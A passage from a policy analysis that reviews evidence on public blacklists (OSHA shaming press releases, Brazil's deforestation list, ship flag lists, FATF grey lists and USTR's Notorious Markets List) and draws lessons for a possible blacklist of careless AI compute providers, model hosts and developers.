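Serious accidents seem to have fallen too. Johnson counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers, and found 0.13 fewer of them near plants just above the threshold, a drop equal to 47% of the comparison group's average. Such accidents are rare, so the estimate is too imprecise to take its size literally. Dividing it by 0.26, as before, would imply that each press release prevented more serious accidents than the comparison workplaces had. It is more credible that accidents fell at all, which matters because a blacklist can easily improve compliance on paper without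 making anyone safer.

The evidence is weaker for the plants that OSHA named. Their compliance appeared to improve a lot, but inspectors returned to few of them, and Johnson calls the result only suggestive. The best-established benefit of these press releases is therefore their effect on firms that OSHA had not named, which saw that they could be named too.

Johnson found that the strength of labour unions explained the improvement at neighbouring workplaces better than managers' fear of a fine. Where unions were strong, nearby workplaces improved, including those without a union of their own. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, also notes that they did not improve at all where unions were weak. If managers had been reacting to news that OSHA was active, they should have concentrated on the kinds of violation in the story,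 but they reduced other kinds at least as much. Workers seem to have used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. So the publicity worked through people who depended on these employers, cared about the danger and had the power to put pressure on them.

Johnson also compared the effect of a press release with that of inspections, and the results vary with how many neighbouring workplaces are counted. In the draft, one press release was equivalent to at least 40 extra inspections, counting only workplaces within five kilometres. In the published article, the figure is 210. In slides also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2022) reports improvement as far as 50 kilometres away and estimates that employers in this wider area improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one.

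Johnson found no sign that the danger had moved to nearby workplaces. Violations fell at those in the same sector and did not change at those in other sectors. A company could still have moved its most dangerous work to another state or abroad, which a study of nearby workplaces would not detect.

Publicity of this kind also depends on inspectors finding violations. OSHA still names employers, and its *News Releases* page for August 2026 includes a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer facing $496,000 in proposed fines for exposing workers to silica. But an analysis by Good Jobs First, a policy research group, found that in the first nine months of President Trump's second term, OSHA brought 35% fewer cases than in the same period of earlier administrations, and its penalties were 47% lower than usual (Insurance Journal, 2026). If OSHA issues press releases only for large fines, a drop in large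 fines gives every employer less reason to fear publicity.

### Brazil's blacklist of municipalities

The Brazilian government blacklisted whole districts. Thirty-six of the Amazon's 547 municipalities accounted for 45% of the region's deforestation in 2007, according to the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation. The environment ministry put those 36 on a public list in 2008, then added seven in 2009 and seven more in 2011. Ibama, the federal environmental police, concentrated its fines and farm embargoes on the listed municipalities.

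Like a blacklist of countries, this one affected the careful and the careless alike. Every farm in a listed municipality faced extra administrative hurdles before it could clear forest legally (Cisneros, Zhou and Börner, 2015, *Naming and Shaming for Conservation*). A municipality could leave the list by bringing its annual deforestation below 40 square kilometres and entering at least 80% of its eligible private land in a public register. Anyone with satellite images and access to the register could check both conditions.

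Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon had been falling since a peak in 2004, so a before-and-after comparison would have included a decline that was already under way. Researchers therefore used unlisted municipalities to estimate what would have happened in the listed ones without the list. *Optimal Environmental Targeting in the Amazon Rainforest* (Assunção, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the list reduced deforestation by 43% in 2009 and 2010 and avoided nearly 50 million tons of carbon emissions. Cisneros, Zhou and Börner compared listed municipalities with unlisted ones that were similar on several measures, including the government's criteria for listing. They also found a distinctly larger drop in the listed municipalities and attribute part of it to the blacklist.

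It is less clear that the naming itself did much. Listing brought closer monitoring, tougher law enforcement, economic sanctions and political pressure, all at about the same time. Assunção and Rocha (2019), in *Getting greener by going black*, conclude that the reduction came mainly from monitoring and law enforcement. On this reading, the list was mainly a way of deciding where to send the police. The 43% reduction is therefore not evidence for an AI blacklist without inspectors, since such a list would lack the monitoring and enforcement that produced most of the reduction in Brazil.

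Assunção and colleagues report significant spillovers into unlisted neighbouring municipalities, where the list also helped to reduce deforestation. This is one of the few cases in which researchers looked directly for displacement, such as ranchers avoiding the police by clearing forest in the next municipality. Landowners in the unlisted municipalities had good reason to be careful, because the ministry kept adding municipalities to the list and the same federal police could easily drive across the boundary. Comparing neighbours cannot rule out that some ranching moved much further away.

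### Ships that change flag

Unlike a forest or a factory, a ship can move from one legal authority to another without leaving its route. Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and is supposed to enforce safety rules on board. Port authorities also check ships under the Paris Memorandum, an agreement that covered 26 European countries and Canada when Laursen (2012) described it in *Flag and Class*. The Memorandum ranks flag states on white, grey and black lists according to their record. In 2012 it added a list covering the performance of classification societies, the companies that certify a ship's condition.

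These lists have consequences because inspectors consider a ship's flag and classification society when deciding which ships to board. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking* page reports that German officers inspect about 1,000 to 1,300 ships a year, find faults on about half and detain about 4%. The owner of a poor ship can try to avoid detention by repairing it or changing its flag.

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, looked for the second response in six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, and so were ships that had done so before. Evasion could produce this pattern, but so could sales of worn-out ships, since a new owner may prefer a different registry for reasons unrelated to inspections. The study had no group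 of ships outside the inspection system, so it is weaker causal evidence than the trials or Johnson's threshold. A count of flag changes also doesn't show whether the seas became more or less safe.

Owners also make repairs. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection, based on 874 repeat inspections. Routine maintenance might account for some of that improvement. Even with a generous allowance for it, inspections probably led to real repairs while some owners of bad ships were changing their paperwork.

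The difference arises because the authorities blacklist a ship's flag, which the owner can replace, but record faults against the ship itself, which keeps the same international identification number for life, whatever its name or flag. For an AI blacklist, the company's name and place of registration correspond to the flag, and the data centre, its owners and its chips correspond to the ship.

### Which AI providers resemble these targets

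Most of the organisations in these studies were lawful businesses that could fix the fault without losing customers, and many couldn't move. Compute providers with poor security fit this description best. A provider that lets one customer see another's data gains nothing from the fault, its engineers can usually repair it, and its business customers have good reason to care. The best approach is probably to send such a provider a detailed private notice with a deadline, then publicise the fault if it does nothing. Nanos and colleagues used a similar method when they tested cloud companies' security. The American spam trial suggests that publicity will have the most effect on the providers with the worst records.

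By contrast, a compute provider that doesn't check who its customers are earns money from the people it would have to turn away, just as web hosts earned money from the owners of phishing sites. Publicity alone did little or nothing to change the behaviour of hosting companies in Asia, so a blacklist's publisher would need help from chip sellers or lenders to influence this kind of provider.

Model hosts differ in how much they lose by removing abusive models. A general site with a million harmless models loses almost nothing when it deletes one built for abuse. Its operator resembles the owner of a hacked website, who often only needed to know exactly what was wrong. A site whose visitors come for abusive models would lose its audience by deleting them, so neither a notice nor a bad reputation is likely to persuade its operator.

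The workplace study may be the best guide to how developers would respond to a blacklist. Public criticism improved safety where workers could act on it, and skilled AI researchers are expensive to replace even if they have no union. A laboratory might therefore test its models more carefully to avoid a listing that would drive away its staff. This works only if the staff share the lister's view of what is irresponsible. A developer whose staff think safety testing is a waste of time would feel much less pressure, much as employers did where unions were weak.

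The finding that neighbours of named firms also behave better is the hardest to apply to compute providers and model hosts. In both the American and the Brazilian case, one national authority could inspect the firms it had named and the firms next door, so neighbours had reason to behave better instead of taking the listed firms' business. The tax havens that hadn't signed treaties with France had no such reason, and French deposits moved to them. An American list of careless cloud companies might well worry other American companies, and foreign ones that depend on American chips. It would worry a host of model weights less if the host were in a country that ignores the list, and such a host could be the first to receive traffic diverted from listed companies.

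## What financial data show about anti-money-laundering grey lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) keeps two lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The milder one, the grey list, carries no FATF penalty, so the response is largely up to banks in other countries. An AI watchdog without legal powers would depend on other companies to act on its blacklist in much the same way. Economists can use banking data to estimate what grey-listing costs a country, but they have a much harder time telling whether it reduces the flow of illicit money.

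### How a country gets on and off the list

A listing usually begins with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work. The FATF decides which countries to evaluate first based on the time since their last assessment, their risk of money laundering and terrorist financing, and the relative size of their economy and financial sector. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, a team of about five experts studies the country's documents and then spends about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting, where they hear the country's objections and decide the final text.

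A country with poor evaluation results normally gets a year of observation to fix the worst faults. New criteria from the FATF (2024) limit which countries it then reviews for listing. It gives priority to its own members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two banks or fewer), and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It reviews the least developed countries only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk. These countries may also get a longer observation period, according to Laura Wiles of Financial Institutions News. The criteria apply to the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years.

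If serious faults remain after the observation period, the FATF and the country agree on an action plan with deadlines. The FATF then announces that the country is under "increased monitoring", which puts it on the grey list. It updates the list every February, June and October. The FATF can blacklist a country that makes too little progress or refuses to cooperate. It then asks other governments to require tougher checks on customers and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as closing branches of that country's banks.

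Algeria's removal shows the usual way off the grey list. The FATF listed Algeria in October 2024 and found in February 2026 that it had substantially completed its action plan, which is the condition for an on-site visit. Inspectors then visited to check that the reforms were in place, and the FATF (2026) removed the country in June. But Syria and Yemen have been on the list since February 2010. The FATF judged in 2014 that both had substantially completed their plans, but war kept inspectors from visiting. A delisting procedure that requires an inspection therefore needs an alternative for places inspectors can't reach.

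On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters, 2026). Monaco had been listed since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026), a total of 28 months. Eighteen of the 22 jurisdictions in the June edition of FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. The black list still consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

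The FATF also warned Vietnam at the October plenary. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, reports that the FATF will consider "next steps" if Vietnam makes no tangible improvements by the next plenary. The FATF can threaten grey-listed countries with the black list, but the threat doesn't always work. Iran, for example, still hasn't carried out most of the action plan it has had since 2016.

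A FATF grey-listing can have legal consequences in some markets but not in others. The FATF asks governments only to take its findings into account when they assess the risk from a grey-listed country, but national law can go further. Until 30 June 2026, British law required banks to make enhanced checks on customers established in grey-listed countries. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), a FATF listing now triggers that duty only for countries on the black list, although banks must still make enhanced checks wherever they find a high risk. According to The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026), the European Union has its own list of high-risk countries, which takes account of the FATF's grey list, and EU banks must apply extra checks to transactions involving those countries.

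### What a listing costs a country

Most banks can't make international payments on their own. A bank in Nairobi, for example, may hold an account with a correspondent, a larger bank abroad that passes its payments on. Correspondents often build country risk ratings into their payment software and update them when the FATF publishes a new list. A payment that used to go through automatically may then have to wait for an employee to examine it. The correspondent may also decide that serving a small foreign bank is no longer worth the effort.

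Lagarda and Verastegui used two designs to estimate how grey-listing affects the money entering a country. Their data cover 86 countries between 2000 and 2024, 45 of which the FATF grey-listed, but their records of payments between banks run only from 2010 to 2017.

In the first, Lagarda and Verastegui compared inflows in the quarters just before and after each listing with what they would otherwise expect. That estimate accounts for the country's own average, conditions that affected all countries in that quarter, and influences such as credit ratings and exchange rates. They let algorithms choose among the dozens of influences that could matter, because researchers who choose by hand can easily end up with the answer they wanted. They report that banking and capital inflows fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a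 quarter, that is $325 million to $650 million less in a quarter.

The second design uses the date of publication. A country cannot choose the quarter in which the FATF lists it, so if inflows had been moving smoothly and dropped in that quarter, the listing is the likely cause. Lagarda and Verastegui compared up to four quarters on each side of the listing and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP. The result changed little when they used three, five or six quarters. They also repeated the test 500 times with false listing dates, chosen from other quarters in which the FATF had published its lists, and found drops close to zero. The fall is therefore unlikely to have been caused by something else that regularly happens in quarters when the FATF publishes its lists.

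Some banks and investors appear to act before the publication date. When Lagarda and Verastegui measured from the first public announcement, bank inflows fell by 1.55 points instead of 1.25, and capital inflows by 1.60 instead of 1.43. Inflows had also begun to slip two quarters before the listing, but only by about 0.1% of GDP, and a joint test of the earlier quarters found no statistically significant decline. Most of the measurable fall came after the country was listed. This fits the account of banks updating their software, since investors who only wanted information about the country could have read the evaluation report months earlier.

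Capital outflows also rose by about 1.8% of quarterly GDP in the first design, though the results for outflows were less consistent. Outflows can include residents moving savings abroad and local companies repaying foreign loans that lenders won't renew.

Inflows recovered only partly once a country left the list. They rose by about 0.8 to 0.9 points in the quarter of delisting, and the rebound was 40% to 70% of the drop across measures. These estimates are less precise than those for listing, but a partial recovery is plausible because a bank that has closed an account must spend money to reopen it and may have found other business in the meantime. A cloud provider whose customers had moved elsewhere could easily recover only partly too, which strengthens the case for a warning period before any listing.

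The losses were not equal across countries. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates from the first design, as a percentage of quarterly GDP, are:

| Countries | Change in bank inflows | Change in capital inflows |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging and developing | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| Advanced | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| More open to trade | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Less open to trade | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Fewer restrictions on capital | −2.0 | −2.5 |
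| More restrictions on capital | −1.4 | −1.9 |

The effects of grey-listing differ most between rich and poor countries. A bank is unlikely to abandon a large, profitable market because of a grey-listing, but it loses little by dropping a small one. A list of countries with careless AI providers might have the same bias, because chip sellers might quickly refuse to supply a data centre in a small economy but be reluctant to lose orders from a large one.

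### Why other studies found more, or nothing

Kida and Paetzold, researchers at the International Monetary Fund, had earlier reported a much larger effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as loans each fell by about 3% or more. Inflows dropped sharply at the time of listing and recovered within a few quarters. Kida and Paetzold suggest that investors may have overreacted at first.

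Both studies measured flows as a share of quarterly GDP and used similar algorithms, so it isn't obvious why the first estimate is three times the second. The small number of advanced economies in Kida and Paetzold's sample can't explain much of the gap, since Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall of only 2.5% in emerging and developing countries. The newer study has seven more years of data and found similar results with several methods, so a fall of around 2% is a better guide than 7.6%, although neither figure is precise.

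Payment records support the idea that banks react to the list. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) used monthly data for 2004 to 2014 from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. According to Kida and Paetzold's account of the study, a grey-listed country received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world. The number of payments it sent did not change consistently, and there was no sign that payments between two grey-listed countries fell. This is the pattern to expect if banks in unlisted countries do the enforcing. However, the figures cover the number of payments, not their value, so a 7% fall could mean a lot of money or very little.

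Other studies found little or no effect. Kudrle (2009) followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found little systematic change in their shares of offshore banking. Balakina and colleagues (2017) studied 126 countries and found no general stigma effect. They did find that bank outflows rose, but inflows did not clearly fall.

One likely reason for these weak results is that Balakina and colleagues used annual data. If inflows fall by 6% of GDP for a single quarter and then recover, the average over the year falls by only 1.5%, which could easily be lost in the normal variation in international finance. Another is that Kudrle studied tax havens, which attract depositors who want secrecy and may not mind a warning that a haven's controls are weak. He measured each haven's share of offshore banking, which would barely change if a crackdown hit many havens at once.

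A more awkward reason is that the studies account for different influences. When Lagarda and Verastegui adjusted only for each country's average and for worldwide conditions in each quarter, they too found no clear fall in bank inflows. The fall became clear only after they added interest rates, credit ratings and similar factors. They argue that the earlier studies missed the effect by leaving these out. That is reasonable, but a sceptic could reply that a result which appears only after adjustment depends on having adjusted correctly. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), who call FATF blacklisting a "rational myth" in their title, likewise found that the estimates change with the sample and the definition of a listing. The best answer to the sceptic is the separate drop at the publication date, because slow-moving influences such as credit ratings have little time to change within a few quarters.

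### Whether listed countries changed their conduct

A list can cost a country money without changing how it behaves, but Julia Morse (2019) found that countries on the FATF's lists were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the terms the FATF requires. She argues that banks and investors use the list as a shortcut for judging risk and do less business with listed countries, which gives their governments a financial reason to pass the law. She also estimated that listing cut bank inflows by around 15% to 16%. This is a percentage of the inflows, so it does not contradict the much smaller estimates expressed as percentages of GDP. According to Kida and Paetzold, Morse's estimate comes from 39 countries, only ten of which the FATF had grey-listed.

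The timing of the new laws is good evidence that the FATF's process as a whole has some effect, but weaker evidence that banks are responsible. An action plan sets out which laws a government must pass and by when, and FATF reviewers come back to check. Some governments might comply because of that attention alone, or because they believe banks will punish them, even if the banks would have done little. This matters for an AI list because the lister needs chip sellers or lenders to take part if governments comply because of bank pressure, but needs competent inspectors more than publicity if they comply because of monitoring.

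Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's summary, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2025) argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while imposing economic costs. A poor country might copy a model law and set up an agency to satisfy inspectors, yet lack the investigators to bring a case. Masciandaro's earlier "false friend" effect is similar but concerns governments that deceive on purpose. When a country lacks trained staff, having its account closed by a foreign bank does little to help it improve, and losing foreign income may make it harder to hire them.

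In response, the FATF can point out that it removes a country from the grey list only after inspectors have visited, and that its current round of evaluations puts more weight on whether controls work in practice. Its 2024 criteria also spare most of the least developed countries, which are most likely to lack capacity. It is too early to tell whether the new evaluations are better at detecting empty reforms.

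Repeat listings give the critics some support. Lagarda and Verastegui give the dates of FATF listings from 2000 to early 2025, and 31 of the 86 countries in their table appear more than once. Myanmar, Nigeria, Panama and the Philippines appear three times. All four countries that the FATF added in 2026 had been on the list before. Kuwait left it in 2015, Papua New Guinea in 2016, and Bosnia and Iraq in 2018.

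More than a third of countries returned to the list, so removal is poor evidence that the problem has gone for good. A second listing doesn't prove that the first reform was fake, though, because the table includes entries from an older list of uncooperative countries, the FATF's standards have become more demanding, and a new government can neglect what its predecessor built. A body that delisted a cloud company for introducing customer checks should plan to test those checks again a year or two later, ideally without telling the company when.

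There is no comparable evidence about money laundering itself. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern pressure in formal financial channels and do not measure whether grey-listing reduces money laundering or the crimes behind it. Their data cannot separate lawful payments from criminal ones. A fall in inflows of 2% of GDP could include a lot of criminal money, or it could be almost entirely export earnings and ordinary loans while money laundering continued as before. An AI lister that counted only a listed compute provider's lost revenue would have the same problem, because it wouldn't know whether the customers who left were attackers or legitimate users such as hospitals.

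### Where the money goes

Some of the missing money may have moved through informal channels instead. Kida and Paetzold tested for this using net errors and omissions, the gap left when a country's recorded international payments don't balance. Money that moves informally tends to show up there. The gap rose slightly when a country was put on the grey list, but by much less than inflows fell. Kida and Paetzold conclude that a small part of the money moved to informal channels and that most of the fall in inflows was genuine.

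That test is useful but limited, because it looks for unrecorded money in the listed country. If a foreign company moves a planned factory from Kenya to Rwanda, Kenya's inflows really fall, but the investment still happens. A launderer who switches to a bank in an unlisted country would be just as hard to detect. Lagarda and Verastegui add that their currency data leave out money-transfer shops and cryptocurrencies, including stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Payments that shift to these channels reduce the economic cost of a listing, but they may be harder for investigators to follow.

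Johannesen and Zucman (2014) studied the campaign against tax havens with banking data that identified both the haven that held a deposit and the country where the depositor lived. They could therefore observe displacement directly, as deposits shifted from havens that had signed treaties with the depositor's country to havens that had not.

A researcher who knew only how much money each haven held might have seen deposits fall in the havens that cooperated and concluded that the campaign had worked. Studies of the grey list mostly have the same limitation, because they measure the total money entering or leaving each country.

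Grey-listing may push less money into other havens than the treaty campaign did. Each treaty covered only two places, so a depositor could use a haven that had no treaty with his country. A grey-listing applies to a country's dealings with the whole world, and the FATF and its regional partners evaluate more than 200 countries and territories by the same standard. A haven that attracts money leaving a listed country may therefore come under review too, though perhaps not for several years. A small AI watchdog that could assess only a few providers in one country would lack that reach.

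### Who bears the cost

Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers instead of checking each one, which is called de-risking. In its statements on the grey list, as FIN-FSA summarises them, the FATF warns against this and against disrupting humanitarian aid, legitimate charity work and the money that migrants send home.

Banks have good commercial reasons to de-risk anyway. Suppose enhanced checks cost a bank $10,000 a year for each client. A mining company that pays $500,000 in fees is still worth keeping, but a shop that pays $2,000 is not, however honest its owner. If the checks miss a launderer, the bank can also face a large fine, but it usually pays no penalty for turning away an honest shopkeeper. De-risking therefore tends to hit small clients hardest, regardless of what they have done.

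Studies that Lagarda and Verastegui review suggest that this happens in practice. Maslen (2023) documents a loss of correspondent banking relationships after grey-listing. De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023) associate grey-listing with lower development aid and less lending from international institutions, so public donors may become cautious as well. Some correspondent relationships would have ended without the list, since international financial bodies have recorded a persistent decline in correspondent banking since 2015. But a slow worldwide trend does not easily explain the drop in inflows that Lagarda and Verastegui find at the moment of publication. They also reason that a fall this large must include a good deal of lawful business, because banks, investors and currency dealers handle mostly legitimate money.

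The British change of June 2026 may help show how much of the damage comes from legal duties. If banks avoided grey-listed countries mainly because the law required expensive checks, British banks should now do more business with them. If banks were mainly being cautious, or haven't changed their software, that business will change little. In that case, a government that wanted to protect honest clients would have to do more than repeal a rule. It could, for instance, make clear that banks won't be fined for honest mistakes if they have checked a client properly.

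An AI blacklist of countries would create similar incentives. If a small company in a listed country wanted to rent chips for medical research, vetting it would cost a foreign cloud provider about as much as vetting a large customer, and the company would bring in far less revenue. The provider might well turn away every small customer from that country. Naming individual providers avoids much of this. A named company can also challenge its listing, as firms do in lawsuits over sanctions. A business that loses its bank or cloud account because of where it is registered may have nobody to appeal to.

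## What the record of piracy watch lists shows

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes the Notorious Markets List each year. The list involves none of the grey list's inspections or action plans and carries no penalty, so a private AI watchdog could produce something much like it. Many of the listed parties are file-sharing sites, online marketplaces and hosting companies, which resemble AI providers more closely than banks or factories do.

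### How USTR makes the list

USTR began naming notorious markets in 2006 as part of a broader report on intellectual property, and has published a separate list since February 2011. Each year it asks for public comments. Film studios, record companies and clothing brands nominate sites they accuse of piracy or counterfeiting, and the accused platforms can submit a defence. USTR then picks prominent examples in consultation with other federal agencies. The *2025 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy* drew on 77 submissions. Published in March 2026, it names 37 online markets, as well as 32 physical markets in 19 countries (USTR, 2026).

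An entry is a few paragraphs long and does not claim that the market has broken any law. USTR hopes the entry will prompt companies and foreign governments to act.

Most of the information in an entry comes from rights holders, so changes from year to year are hard to interpret. USTR's *2023 Review of Notorious Markets for Counterfeiting and Piracy* (2024) credited IndiaMART, an Indian wholesale marketplace, with a dedicated complaint form for brand owners and faster responses. The 2025 edition reports that IndiaMART "still has no dedicated IP reporting tool" and has made no measurable progress. IndiaMART may have scrapped the form, or less satisfied brands may have written to USTR. Likewise, the share of takedown requests that the French file-sharing site 1fichier answered appears to have fallen from 23.85% to 0.38%, but each figure comes from a single rights holder.

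USTR also has a lot of freedom over whom to name. It received complaints about TikTok Shop, Facebook and Instagram that it describes as similar to those about listed markets, but it promised to monitor the three platforms instead of listing them. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, criticised USTR for leaving out the shopping sites Temu, AliExpress and SHEIN.

Removal from the list is just as informal. USTR may drop a market because it closed, lost popularity, cleaned up, began cooperating, or stopped being a noteworthy example. USTR gives these as general possibilities and often does not say which one applied. It adds that some markets it no longer names still need to improve. The operator of a listed website has to guess what to fix from the complaints in its entry, whereas a country on the FATF's grey list knows which faults it has to fix.

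### What became of the online markets named in 2023

The 2023 edition named 39 online markets. Comparing it with the 2025 edition gives the following outcomes:

| Outcome by the 2025 edition | Number | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Still listed under the same name | 25 | Including The Pirate Bay, Sci-Hub, DHgate and Taobao |
| Listed under a successor's name | 2 | Aniwatch, 2embed |
| Gone after action by police or courts | 4 | Fmovies, BestBuyIPTV, NSW2U, TorrentGalaxy |
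| Gone after reporting new controls | 2 | WeChat, Shopee |
| Gone after leaving the business | 1 | Bukalapak |
| Gone for unclear reasons | 5 | Amarutu, Pelisplus, Shabakaty, Spider, SSYouTube |

Some of these classifications are debatable. TorrentGalaxy went offline in February 2025, and USTR attributes this only partly to a Dutch court order that blocked it. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Trade Representative Lists the Most Notorious Piracy Threats* notes that a Vietnamese court convicted BestBuyIPTV's operator, so BestBuyIPTV counts as a police case. WeChat and Shopee reported new controls, but USTR may have dropped the two platforms for other reasons.

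The list changes slowly. The 2024 edition dropped eight names and added seven, for a total of 38. The 2025 edition dropped six and added five. Most of the names dropped in these two years belonged either to lawful businesses or to operations that faced police action, and only the removals of lawful businesses could plausibly count as reform.

Listing may not be why 14 of the 39 markets (36%) disappeared. Pirate sites close all the time, and USTR chooses the famous ones, which the police and the film industry are usually pursuing already. A fair test would compare these markets with sites that rights holders nominated but USTR left out. If 36% of those also disappeared within two years, the listing probably made no difference.

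Several sites that rights holders nominated in October 2026 closed before USTR could have listed them. Streamed, which supplied live sports video to dozens of pirate sites, shut down that month without giving a reason and referred visitors to five rivals (Van der Sar, 2026, *Streamed, the Live Sports Engine Behind Many Pirate Sites, Shuts Down*). Two others, 1Shows and StreamEX, closed days after the film industry's anti-piracy alliance, ACE, asked a California court to help identify their operators (Van der Sar, *1Shows and StreamEX Shut Down as ACE Seeks Their Operators' Identities*). The nomination may have frightened their operators, but the court request is a more obvious reason to close. If USTR had already listed these sites, someone could easily have credited the list with closing them.

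A market's location seems to matter a great deal to whether it stays on the list. The 2023 edition linked seven markets to Russia, including the social network VK and the file-sharing site Rapidgator, and all seven were still listed in 2025. Four others had operators in Vietnam, where police and prosecutors have worked with American investigators. By 2025, none of those four was listed under the same name; two were gone and two had successors. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a listing helps when the local government is willing to act on it. The Bulgarian site RARBG closed in 2023 after seven straight years on the list, shortly after Bulgaria announced a tougher piracy law.

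Some of the sites that stayed on the list grew. The Latin American streaming service Cuevana offered more than 7,000 titles in 2023 and more than 19,000 in 2025, and the film site YTS went from 32,000 films to 62,000. But monthly visits to Streamtape, a video host that pays its uploaders, fell by half between August 2023 and August 2025, from 27.2 million to 13.6 million. Without similar figures for unlisted sites, these changes are weak evidence about the list's effect.

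### Two sites that came back under new names

Zoro.to, a popular site for pirated Japanese animation, was run from Vietnam. Rights holders shut it down in July 2023, and it reappeared as Aniwatch. By the time USTR listed Aniwatch in January 2024, it was one of the most popular pirate streaming sites in the world. It became HiAnime in March 2024, and USTR listed it under that name in the next two editions of its list.

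The piracy site kept growing after the shutdown and the first listing. *全球最大动漫盗版网站覆灭！月活跃用户超1.5亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese gaming site 3DM, puts the piracy site's peak at 364 million visits in October 2024. It still had 244 million in August 2025.

HiAnime closed in March 2026, the month USTR published the 2025 edition. Police action is a better explanation for the closure than the listing, which is unlikely to have been the cause because the same operation had continued through two earlier listings. In July ACE confirmed that Vietnam had arrested seven people. Investigators said they had run more than 100 sites since 2020. A Hanoi court sentenced the four main operators to between seven and a half and ten years in prison, mostly for a crime other than piracy (Archer (2026), in *HiAnime*). Prosecutors had also charged them with money laundering.

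2embed has a similar history, but it is not over. The service collected pirated films and supplied them to other websites, so anyone could open a pirate site without storing films. When ACE shut it down in mid-2023, at least 520 popular sites used it, which together received about 400 million visits a month. 2embed was soon running again on new domains. By its 2025 edition, USTR was listing a successor network, MegaCloud, which supplied only about 260 sites but reached over 600 million visitors a month. A list that named only individual pirate sites would have missed the supplier that hundreds of them used.

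In the 2023 edition of its list, USTR urged governments to pursue piracy sites' owners and operators as well as the sites. A model host could copy its files to a new domain as quickly as a piracy site can, so naming the people behind it would help only if someone with legal powers acted on the blacklist entry.

### Lawful marketplaces

Online shopping platforms have a reputation and plenty of legitimate sales to protect, so by the earlier reasoning they should be more willing to reform than pirate sites. Several at least respond by sending USTR an account each year of their new tools against counterfeits.

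DHgate, a Chinese wholesale platform that sells mainly to foreigners, introduced seller vetting and harsher penalties for repeat offenders before the 2023 edition. Rights holders welcomed this but reported that sellers often used forged identity documents. One brand searched the platform for its own name and judged every result to be fake. Two years later, DHgate had added automated screening, made its trial scheme for brand owners permanent and published a guide for police. Some brands now described a good relationship with it, but others still found plenty of counterfeits from sellers who had learned to misspell brand names and blur logos in their photographs.

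DHgate had made an effort, but nobody can tell from the two entries whether it sold fewer fakes, because USTR doesn't buy a fixed sample of goods each year and count the counterfeits. An AI lister could avoid this problem by repeating its undercover rentals every year instead of counting a provider's new policies.

Shopee, a Singaporean marketplace, is the best candidate for a company that was removed because it reformed. In 2023 rights holders reported faster takedowns and fewer visible fakes. They cited its Taiwanese and Vietnamese sites as good examples but complained about those in Brazil and Indonesia. ABS-CBN's *Fake goods ban in place, Shopee says after US flagging* reports that the company responded to its listing by promising to strengthen its protections. IPOPHL, the Philippine intellectual property office, vouched for its cooperation after the 2024 edition. USTR then left Shopee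 out of the 2025 edition. Reform is the most likely reason, but USTR has not given one.

Bukalapak, an Indonesian competitor, left the list for a different reason. It stopped selling physical goods in February 2025 and kept only virtual products such as phone credit, so sellers could no longer offer physical counterfeits there. BNN Bloomberg's *TikTok, Alibaba push Indonesia e-commerce pioneer Bukalapak into retreat* (2025) attributes the decision to competition from larger rivals, including Shopee and TikTok. Physical goods brought in less than 3% of Bukalapak's revenue, according to Hadi (2025), in *Closing product marketplace will boost profitability, Bukalapak says*. The company would probably have made the same decision even if USTR had never named it. Counterfeiters who had sold on Bukalapak could also open shops on its larger rivals' platforms.

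The removal of Tencent's WeChat in the 2024 edition is harder to explain. *Tencent's WeChat removed from US' so-called notorious markets list* (2025), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes years in which Tencent disputed its listing and told USTR about its efforts against counterfeits. The 2023 edition had already acknowledged some of those efforts, though test purchases still turned up many fakes. The removal came days after the US Defense Department put Tencent on a separate list of companies it accuses of working with China's military (The Standard's *US removed Tencents WeChat from a list of notorious markets*). That listing had already pushed down Tencent's shares, so coming off one list may do little for a company that has just been added to another.

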